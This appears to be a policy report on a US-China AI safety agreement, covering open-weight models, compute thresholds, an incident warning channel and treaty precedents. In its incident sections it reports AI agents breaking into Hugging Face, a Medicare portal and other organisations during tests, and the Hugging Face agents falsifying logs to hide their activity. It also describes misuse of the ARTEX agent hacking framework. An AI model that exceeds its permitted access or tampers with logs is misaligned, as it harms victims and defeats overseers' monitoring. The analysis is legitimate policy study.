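The best-documented recent misuse of an open-weight model is the campaign behind CrowdStrike's count of 14 countries. Over 11 days from 17 October, a group that the security firm calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. Nineteen were American organisations in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear energy. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers entered and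 worked inside the networks of nine of the targets, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

The attackers used ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. They ran it mainly on DeepSeek's model, with a human giving instructions in Mandarin. The program's author withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

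This campaign is only limited evidence that open weights have escaped Beijing's control. ARTEX also works with closed models, and the attackers used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. Neither account establishes whether they ran DeepSeek's weights themselves or paid for DeepSeek's online service. If they paid for the service, the company could have closed their accounts, and Beijing could have told it to. CrowdStrike also reserves the name "Panda" for groups it links to China, usually to the state. If the group works for the Chinese government, Xi could order his own officials to stop it, whether or not he controls DeepSeek.

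An earlier ARTEX campaign against South Korean financial institutions fits this scenario better. CrowdStrike thought it was probably the work of an individual in China with no confirmed link to the state. Google's researchers have also seen extortion gangs use the program since late August. A promise between presidents would cover these people, but neither president commands them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

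How soon this matters for an agreement depends on the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January. On the index it used, which combines many tests of general ability, the average gap in score was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

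The most detailed measurements for hacking are in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from technically minded novice to expert level. On these, GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, did as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before. AISI also put the models through simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

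AISI warned that these figures cover only hacking and don't show how capable the models are at other tasks. The simulated networks have no active defenders. The results also don't predict whether open models will soon match the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. But AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

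Other estimates of the lag are similar but differ in detail. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall, while Epoch AI finds a larger gap on hacking than overall. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the lag for Chinese models could grow to nine months, because developers had lost access to rented chips and American companies had made it harder to train new models on the answers of existing ones (distillation). Overall, the lag appears to have been between four and seven months for most of 2026 and may now be growing.

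### If the agreement covers only closed models

Suppose that Trump and Xi keep their promises perfectly, but only for closed models. In January 2027 an American company is about to sell a model that can break into power grids, and the government blocks it. Chinese officials do the same to a closed model at home, but nobody restrains open releases. If open models lag closed ones by four months, anyone can download a comparable model in May, and if the lag is seven or nine months, in August or October. After that, the agreement still forbids companies to sell this ability through a service they can monitor, even though anyone can get it without monitoring. The companies would point this out, and both governments would be under pressure to drop the rule.

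These dates could move. American companies allege that open developers learn partly by distilling closed models, which several Chinese laboratories deny. If the allegation is true, the agreement would by itself lengthen the lag a little, because developers can't distill a model that was never sold. A sudden jump also takes longer to match than a routine improvement. GLM-5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI estimates that it was level with closed models from roughly the previous January or February, before the jump that Mythos Preview made.

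Most importantly, the lag depends on people's choices. Every current open model comes from a company that governments could find, and the lag would grow a great deal if Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all stopped publishing their best weights. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model in November. But a single company that keeps publishing can supply everybody, so a restriction on open releases needs nearly complete compliance. A restriction on closed models can work with less compliance, because governments can make a company that breaks it switch the product off.

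### A threshold that wears out

An agreement that covered open models would need to define which ones. The usual method is to count the arithmetic operations used in training, since officials can estimate this before the model exists. Both the FRONTIER Act and the Chinese draft contain the figure 10²⁶, so negotiators might well settle on it.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ after *t* years.

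| | Threefold gain each year | Sixfold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| **Today** | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| **After one year** | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| **After two years** | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

So after a year, a developer could reach the forbidden capability without breaking any rule, because its training run would be well under the limit. After two years at the faster rate, the run would be slightly smaller than the one behind DeepSeek V3 in 2024. DeepSeek estimated the rental cost of that run at less than $6 million, not counting earlier experiments. At that price, there would be far more possible developers than companies that MOFCOM invites to meetings.

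Neither rate is well established. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The plausible range was five to fourteen months, or about 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Threefold is therefore near the middle of the estimate, and sixfold is a little beyond the fast end. The estimate covers the main phase of training, but much recent progress has come from later phases and from letting models work longer on each answer. Nobody has a good estimate for hacking in particular.

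Epoch AI's table of models shows that the size of a training run is already a poor guide to a model's capability. It lists about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 got almost the same score on the index with about 4 × 10²⁴, an eighth as many. Three months of progress at either rate can't explain a difference that large. Some of it is probably error in the estimates, some is DeepSeek's skill, and some may come from learning from other companies' models, whose training compute isn't included in DeepSeek's total.

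Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but a lower limit covers more harmless models. GPT-4, a 2023 model that is weak by current standards, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a limit that followed the threefold column would cover it by the second year. Negotiators could instead define the limit by what a model can do. That would avoid the problem, but someone would have to test each model before release, and CAISI can't require that.

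### The case for publishing weights

Governments still have reasons to allow open releases. Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders examine it, as they did with Kimi K3. It also means, as AISI notes, that a provider can't change or withdraw a model that a user already has.

That last point matters especially to countries without a frontier developer, since they would otherwise rent their AI from a foreign company that could raise the price or cut them off. Open models are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help a university in Nairobi as well as a criminal.

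Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. And if only a handful of companies controlled the best AI, governments might become like the politicians in "Silicon Blackmail", who are afraid to regulate the firms they depend on.

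One weakness in the argument about concentrated power is that most of the capable open models now come from China. Homeland Security Newswire points out that an institution able to spread these models abroad can also ration them. Countries would keep the versions they had, but Beijing could hold back the next ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it doesn't leave the field to China. This would give Singapore or Japan a real choice of supplier, but it would do little to stop attackers, who could still download whichever model suits them best.

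The strongest reply to the case for openness is that a lag of four to seven months is worth having if defenders use it, even if a capability can't stay secret for ever. AISI describes the lag as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can prepare before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. The organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview got such a head start.

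The months of delay help fast defenders more than slow ones. In a report of October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. It did so for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's makers can respond by shipping fixes faster, and a few months is plenty of time to reorganise their release process. Henry Papadatos, who thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Power companies are also slow to change. Many of them run decades-old control equipment that they can update only during a planned shutdown, so a seven-month delay might end before some of them had started updating.

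## How a warning about an AI incident would cross the border

If a power company needs months to update its control equipment, a warning of an attack can still help it protect itself for a few days by disconnecting some of the equipment or putting more staff on watch. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is for such warnings about AI systems, but the two governments have said little publicly about how it will work.

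Suppose that an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, and the agent gets onto the internet and into the computers of a Chinese port. Six things have to happen before a warning does Beijing any good:

1. The company notices that something has gone wrong.
2. It works out that its own model is the cause.
3. It tells the US government.
4. American officials decide that the event is serious enough to report to Beijing.
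5. They send the warning.
6. Chinese officials believe it and act on it.

The September agreement is about the fifth step. If any of the first four fails, the line will be open but American officials will have nothing to send.

### From the company to its government

To notice an escape, a company has to monitor its agents, even during tests, and keep records that the agents can't change. The signatories of the White House Accord promised to monitor their models, but monitoring can fail if agents falsify the logs. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity this way, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA.

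Tracing an intrusion to a particular model requires evidence from both the victim and the developer. The victim can see what the intruder did and which internet addresses it used, but usually only the developer can match those to one of its own tests. Neither country seems to have a rule requiring the two to compare records, and a developer that expects a lawsuit has a reason to delay doing so.

Domestic control matters most at the third step. Paul Triolo, who specialises in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could usefully agree on a threshold for notifying each other. In early December 2026, neither had such a system. California's incident reports go to a state office, and the state's definition of an incident mostly covers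 deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a quiet break-in might not count. China requires organisations that suffer a serious cyber incident to report it within hours, but this duty falls on the victim, not on the company whose model caused the damage.

Without domestic reporting rules, neither government can learn much from the other's silence. If Beijing hears nothing from Washington for a year, there may have been no incidents, American companies may have hidden them, or Washington may have known and kept quiet. A law requiring companies to report incidents would largely rule out the possibility that they hid them. It would also make it harder for a government to claim that it didn't know, which might be one reason to put off passing such a law.

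### From one government to the other

Officials who receive a report of an AI incident need a threshold for alerting the other country, and the proposals so far differ widely. Before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital.

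An agent that read files in a Chinese ministry without damaging anything would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Whether it met the American threshold would depend on who was judging. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu, identifies who judges as the main unsettled question. It says Beijing insists on reciprocity and doesn't want one side to define a serious threat for both.

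A low threshold could produce too many warnings. According to Huxiu, the British organisation CLTR had counted 1,664 cases of AI systems acting out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. If even a small share of cases at that rate went through the channel, officials might stop reading the messages carefully. But a threshold based on harm would leave out the quiet intrusions that look most like spying. Bessent has said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. Triolo's trigger is better for that purpose, perhaps limited to intrusions into government systems and important infrastructure.

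Sending the warning is technically the easiest step, but it needs people. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or similarly important infrastructure, should reach both leaders quickly. Bessent and He Lifeng could pass on such a message, but they can't be the ones who read an agent's logs at all hours.

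Chinese officials then have to decide whether to believe what they hear. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack. A similar difficulty arose in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course, but Washington called it a surveillance balloon and shot it down. The Pentagon then tried to arrange a call between the defence ministers, but China declined, although the two ministries had had a hotline for years.

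The timing of a warning affects how far the other side can trust it. A government that was spying on a port would be unlikely to tell the port's owner before anyone noticed the intrusion, so an early warning is fairly good evidence of an accident. The same message sent a month after the port discovered the intrusion would sound like an excuse.

The company's records would help support a late warning, but they might reveal what an unreleased model can do or describe a software flaw that other organisations have not yet fixed. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, and that how long it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

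### Three incidents from 2026

The American companies' own incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how long each step takes.

| | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the intrusion happened** | 18 June | 11–13 July | From April |
| **When the developer traced it to its own model** | August | 20 July | By 30 July |
| **First known disclosure** | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July | Anthropic told the public on 30 July |
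| **Time from the start to that disclosure** | 84 days | 5 days | Three to four months |

In the slowest OpenAI case, an agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. At least 44 of the 84 days passed before the company learned of it, so a law requiring immediate reports would have saved at most 40 days. Triolo is right that governments need such laws, but in this case a rule about monitoring would have saved more time. A reporting duty alone could do some harm, since a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less hard.

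If the portal had belonged to a Chinese province, Beijing would have waited even longer for an explanation than Canberra did. OpenAI told Canberra directly, but it doesn't offer its services in China and would probably have told Washington first. American officials would then have had to decide whether to tell Beijing, and whom to contact there, because the two governments didn't agree on the channel until about two weeks after 10 September. If the portal's administrators had noticed the intrusion in June, Chinese officials would have had nearly three months to form their own view of it.

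The Hugging Face case went much faster, mainly because the victim noticed and went public within days. Suppose the agents had attacked Alibaba's site, ModelScope, on the same dates. Alibaba would have told Beijing by 16 July that hundreds of coordinated agents had broken in and tampered with logs. Nobody in Washington could have explained this before 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. If Beijing had called on the 17th, an American official would have truthfully said that he didn't know who was responsible, which is the same answer a government that had ordered the attack would have given.

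So the channel would need to carry questions as well as warnings. An official in Washington who got such a question would need a way to put it to every large developer that day. This is feasible because there are only a few of them, but no federal official has a clear right to an answer.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into real organisations during tests, in breaches dating back to April. The victims waited at most three to four months for Anthropic to tell them, and it may have done so before the public disclosure. Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May, before that disclosure. If one of the victims had been Chinese and had detected the intrusion, Xi might have raised it with Trump before Trump knew about it.

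In a fourth case, no company had to report anything. Huxiu retells a CNN story from September about an American intelligence analyst who used an AI chatbot that spring to examine information on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. According to Huxiu, CNN had four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they knew nothing about it.

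If the story is accurate, the US government knew everything within hours, and Beijing apparently learned of it from American television months later. No law on company reporting would have changed that. It is unclear whether an operation that officers cancelled in time would count as an incident. Huxiu points out that the trade talks at which officials discussed the channel began two days after CNN's story, though neither government has connected the two.

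### When the model is Chinese

In October 2026, a security research group with roots in California reported a "fleet" of agents linked to Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent's AI division replied that some agents had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior" but said it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). As in the Hugging Face case, outsiders made the problem public first.

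Tencent also said that the activity came from its evaluations of other companies' models. This complicates the second step, because the company that tests a model may not be the one that built it, and each may expect the other to report. If a Chinese company tests an American model and the model misbehaves, it isn't obvious which government should warn the other.

Chan told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", which is already weak abroad. A confidential channel would partly solve this, since a company could tell Beijing without telling its customers. Beijing can also demand records from a company in a way that Washington can't. But Chinese officials would still have to give new evidence that a Chinese model is dangerous to a US administration that already restricts Chinese developers' access to chips. A warning meant for an American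 victim is most likely to fail at the fourth step, because Chinese officials may decide not to pass on what they know.

### When no company can report

If the anonymous attacker described earlier retrained a downloaded Chinese model and used it to shut down an American port, the developer would have nothing to notice, trace or report. The port's staff would know first, and the US government would probably find out before any other government.

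Investigators may never establish which model the attacker used, as with the second model behind the Vapor Panda attacks, and an altered copy is even harder to recognise. Even if they firmly identified the model, Washington would learn only which company had published the weights, possibly a year earlier.

In this case Washington can use the channel only to ask a question, and Beijing's truthful answer is that it doesn't know. China can't support that answer with company records, as Washington eventually could have done for OpenAI's agents, but it could still help the investigation. Police could seize any servers the attacker rented in China, and the model's developer could tell American investigators how the model behaves and which weaknesses it tends to exploit. A government behind the attack would probably withhold or delay that help, so American officials could learn more from whether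 and how quickly Beijing helped than from its denial.

It isn't clear that the two governments mean the channel to cover such attacks. Sisson divides possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI, and the port attack would fall into the second group. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent spoke before Shenzhen of each side warning of serious incidents involving its own models. Read literally, that would include a Chinese open-weight model running on a computer in Brazil, and Beijing would have to warn of events it cannot see.

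A warning before publication would be more practical. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 for two weeks. If it had told Beijing about the coming release in that time, Beijing could have warned Washington. That would have been the last chance for an identifiable company that knew about the danger to report it.

### What Shenzhen settled

AFP reported before the November summit in Shenzhen that Trump and Xi would work out the details of the channel there, but there is no public sign that they did. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the summit, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump favoured minimal safeguards, but when asked afterwards what they would be, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump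 se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent gave a television interview the next day, and neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported him announcing any progress on the channel.

There is still no public answer on who staffs the warning channel, what counts as an incident, how quickly a government must send a warning, or what the other must do when it receives one. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the two sides had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Neither government seems to have published any results from that round by early December.

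The two governments may have settled some of the details in private. Telephone numbers and the names of duty officers ought to be secret anyway. But the threshold for reporting an incident can't stay secret for long, because companies need to know what to report.

The two armed forces are also slow to agree on safety procedures, although they have far more practice and command the ships and aircraft involved. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss it. Yet a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing announced after Xi's September visit, was still unfinished in November. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow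 progress to differing views within the US administration. The AI channel is newer and also depends on companies.

### How much to expect

VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two governments' relationship can bear. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to give anything away.

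American politics is another reason for doubt. Kratsios had already said in New Delhi that he rejected global governance of AI, and after the September announcement he wrote that dialogue must not "drift" towards it. Anyone who shares that view could easily attack a federal law that made OpenAI report its accidents, partly so that officials could tell Beijing about them. The two governments can agree on a threshold and a telephone number without annoying anyone at home, but the reporting rules that Triolo puts first would annoy the companies and, in Washington, probably the president.

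The more hopeful experts don't expect much more from the next few meetings than McGuire does. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve talks, but calls a grand bargain "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. McGuire accepts that dialogue could help both sides understand the risks and build some confidence.

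They differ on whether small talks lead to larger ones. The balloon affair supports McGuire, since a hotline existed and China declined the call. But it also supports the Institute's argument, because officials who had been in regular contact might have been more willing to answer. The Hugging Face dates also support the Institute's argument. For at least four days in July, Washington's only honest answer to a Chinese victim would have been "we don't know yet." An official who had heard that answer before, and had received a true explanation a week later, would have some reason to wait for one.

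The two sides could start building that record with incidents that are already public. VOA's experts suggested exchanging information about recent cases as a reasonable first result. Bessent's staff could explain how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, and He Lifeng's could do the same for Tencent's. Neither side would have to admit to anything new, and each government would find out whether it can get a full answer from its own companies.

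## Earlier agreements that depended on controlling private firms

Governments have previously made promises that only private companies or individuals could keep. China joined a worldwide ban on a gas that destroys the ozone layer, which required its chemical and foam factories to stop making and using the gas. In 2015 it told Barack Obama that it would not knowingly support hackers who stole business secrets, and in 2018 it told Donald Trump that it would act against Chinese sellers of the opioid fentanyl. Apparent breaches followed all three promises, and foreign governments had to work out whether Beijing had cheated or had lost control of its people.

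Arms control is the more usual model for AI agreements, but it helps less with that question. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five international security agreements, and the cheating it describes was mostly by governments. No private company caused the breach when the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons, Syria used chemical ones, or Russia stopped admitting American nuclear inspectors.

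### Why governments break agreements

Lawyers and political scientists have argued about why agreements are broken since the early 1990s. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) assumes that governments generally mean to keep their treaties. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove this, or the opposite view that governments break their word whenever it suits them. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear which view that record supports. They find their assumption plausible because governments would have little reason to spend years negotiating treaties they meant to ignore, and because officials follow established rules by habit instead of constantly reassessing the national interest.

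If most governments intend to keep their agreements, apparent breaches need another explanation. Chayes and Chayes offer three: the wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the means to do what it promised, or the change takes time and an observer has checked too early.

A government's lack of means to keep a promise matters most when the promise covers AI companies. Chayes and Chayes compare the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests with treaties to cut sulphur dioxide. Only governments test nuclear weapons, so even a very poor one can keep the test ban. But power companies and drivers produce sulphur dioxide, so a government that promises to cut it has to pass a law, write detailed regulations, hire people with technical knowledge and pay for enforcement, and may still miss its target. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons is like the test ban, while a promise that no company will release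 a dangerous model is like the sulphur treaties.

Rich governments also fail to control private firms. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany for its nuclear weapons programme. Chayes and Chayes presume that few governments had more will or ability to control such exports than these two.

As lawyers, they treat the three explanations as "defenses" that a government accused of a breach can plead only if it acted in good faith. They think it is perhaps fair to blame a government that never took the formal legal steps, whatever its domestic politics. By that standard, Washington could not yet plead weakness if a Californian company sold the model that Trump had promised Xi to keep off the market, because it has no statute against the sale to enforce.

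In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government deliberately breaks an agreement, from involuntary defection, in which it is unable to comply. His main example of involuntary defection was a leader who signs in good faith and then can't get the deal ratified at home. He also saw that a government that cheats deliberately can pretend it had no choice.

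Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that governments keep most of their treaties but dispute the reason. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts in her district and in one that kept its budget, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, not noticing that her own orchestras have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect somebody to break, so a high rate of compliance may show only that most treaties require little.

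Downs and his colleagues call the amount asked the depth of an agreement, meaning how far governments must depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements need stronger punishments, because cheating on them pays better. Suppose a government gains *g* once by cheating, and its partner then withdraws cooperation worth *b* a year for *T* years. If the government values next year's benefits at a fraction *d* of this year's, cheating doesn't pay as long as

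*g* ≤ *b* × (*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ᵀ).

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, *d* is about 0.95. Two years of punishment then deter cheating that gains a country up to about 1.9 times *b*, and permanent punishment deters cheating that gains it up to 19 times *b*. In Downs and colleagues' example, two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and two rounds of punishment are enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent. Endless punishment can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts get deeper.

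From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers pumped into the sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal amount or more. Governments later required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water and agreed that ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and nearly every tanker complied. International fisheries commissions did much worse. Rich countries could have monitored their own fleets, but they saw little reason to restrain their fishermen while other countries let theirs overfish. The United States and China could likewise each see little reason to restrain their AI companies while the other does not.

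The two accounts recommend different responses to a breach. Chayes and Chayes would have a partner ask what went wrong and offer help, as the United States did when it paid to secure nuclear weapons in the former Soviet republics. Downs and his colleagues would deter cheating with penalties. An agreement on AI developers would need both, because it would place heavy demands on governments that may not be able to meet them. But a penalty severe enough to deter a government that wants to cheat would also fall on one whose company had evaded its control, and if the penalty were permanent, a single uncontrolled company could end the agreement.

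### CFC-11: a banned gas in the air

Manufacturers once used the gas CFC-11 in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, governments agreed to end production everywhere by 2010 because the gas destroys the ozone layer. Downs and his colleagues cited the protocol as an example of a shallow agreement, since most of the early cuts in emissions came before governments had ratified it. But the later stages required more of developing countries, and the Multilateral Fund paid Chinese companies to close their CFC plants.

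Air measurements provided the evidence that somebody was still making CFC-11. Two networks measure the gas at 13 remote sites around the world, according to a 2021 fact sheet by NOAA, the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency. Old refrigerators and foam still leak CFC-11, but with no new production its concentration should have fallen faster after 2010. Instead, by 2013 it was falling more slowly. Scientists first reported in 2018 that emissions had risen and that somebody was probably producing the gas again.

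Scientists then had to find out where the extra emissions came from. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes when polluted air blew over them, and the spikes had grown since 2012. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes how the scientists used weather data to model the paths of the plumes. Most of the extra gas came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, about 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

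Air samples could not identify the companies, but the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, did so by talking to them. Its report *Blowing It* (2018) gave evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11 to make insulating foam, and their executives described this as common practice in the industry.

The scientists' estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year, show the rise and the fall.

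| | Worldwide | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| **2008–12, before the rise** | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| **From 2014 to 2017 or 2018** | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| **2019** | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

China responded quickly once the accusation was public. An environment ministry spokesman insisted that the country "always earnestly fulfills its obligations" under environmental treaties, according to China Daily's *Ministry reiterates zero-tolerance toward use of banned ozone-depleting substance*. Inspectors visited 1,172 companies in August 2018 and found CFC-11 in materials at ten of them, according to the refrigeration news site Cooling Post. Authorities also closed two illegal production sites, in Liaoning and Henan, and seized 29.9 tonnes of the gas. By September 2019 the ministry had held four workshops for 370 local enforcement officers, and ten chemical producers had set up a hotline with rewards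 for informers, according to a paper China submitted to the UN Environment Programme.

The official figures are hard to reconcile with the measurements. Ten companies out of 1,172 is less than 1 per cent, which doesn't look like common practice. Perhaps EIA generalised from too few conversations, or companies cleaned up in the month between its report and the inspections. The quantities differ much more. China Daily cites official figures of 84 tonnes of CFC-11 seized and destroyed in 14 cases between 2010 and mid-2018. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 extra tonnes every year, and the scientists think far more than that went into foam and has yet to escape.

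Until 2018, Beijing's own enforcement had missed nearly all the illegal trade. This fits the Chayeses' account of a government without enough capacity, and emissions did fall after the government tried harder. But lack of capacity can't fully explain this failure. No one had misread the treaty, and the foam makers broke the law because the banned gas was cheap and worked well. A central government that inspected 1,172 companies in one month could presumably have done so in 2014. Most likely, officials did not know how large the trade was and had little reason to look.

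Enforcement may also deserve less credit than the dates suggest. Producers make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, usually along with CFC-12, so NOAA used emissions of those two chemicals to date the drop in production to 2017 and 2018. Some of the drop may therefore have happened before the scientists published their findings in May 2018. The problem was also not completely over. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the global fall, and there are too few monitoring stations to identify where the rest occurred. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* reports that the region was still emitting about 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year. That doesn't prove illegal production, since companies can still legally use the chemical to make others.

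This case resembles the AI scenario in some respects. The central government had made the promise, scattered companies broke it for profit, and foreigners found out before Beijing admitted anything. The gas already in the walls of buildings will keep leaking for years and, like a released open-weight model, cannot be recalled.

But gas crosses borders, so scientists in South Korea and Japan could measure China's emissions without entering a Chinese factory or asking Beijing's permission. When somebody in Hebei copies a model's weights or retrains it to write attack code, there are no emissions for other countries to measure. Governments can learn about it only from the person who did it, an online service that person used, or the damage.

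A single violation also matters more with software. One foam factory that inspectors miss adds a little to a global total, and NOAA expects the whole episode to add less than 2.5 per cent to the chlorine that long-lived gases put into the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol could still work after a few years of poor enforcement in China, but one upload would defeat a ban on releasing a particular AI model. A delay like the roughly five years between the rise in emissions and the public accusation would also be a problem, because a model that was dangerous at the start of such a period would be obsolete by the end.

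### Fentanyl: a ban that moved the trade

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid about fifty times as strong as heroin. By 2017, Americans were ordering it online and receiving it from China in small parcels, which often held less than a kilogram at more than 90 per cent purity. In January 2018, US Senate investigators reported that more than 300 Americans had paid six online sellers, and that seven of them had died of overdoses. Beijing already controlled 25 fentanyl-type substances, but chemists could change the molecule slightly and sell a version not yet on the list.

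When Trump and Xi met in Buenos Aires on 1 December 2018, Xi agreed to control all fentanyl-type drugs as a single class. The rule took effect on 1 May 2019 and covered any drug with fentanyl's basic structure, including those not yet invented. That November, a court in Hebei convicted nine people of trafficking fentanyl to the United States and gave one of them a suspended death sentence. American agents had helped with the investigation.

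The promise worked as worded. Direct shipments of fentanyl from China to the United States fell sharply after May 2019, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). American officials could see the drop because customs officers and postal inspectors now found few parcels. But Chinese companies began selling precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and Mexican criminal groups turned them into the drug. Deaths in the United States from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to almost 74,000 in 2022.

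Chayes and Chayes give an example of the same gap between keeping an agreement and solving the problem. Members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population collapsed. Similarly, Xi kept his promise to control fentanyl-type drugs, but he had not promised to stop the sale of precursors, many of which had legitimate uses and were legal in China.

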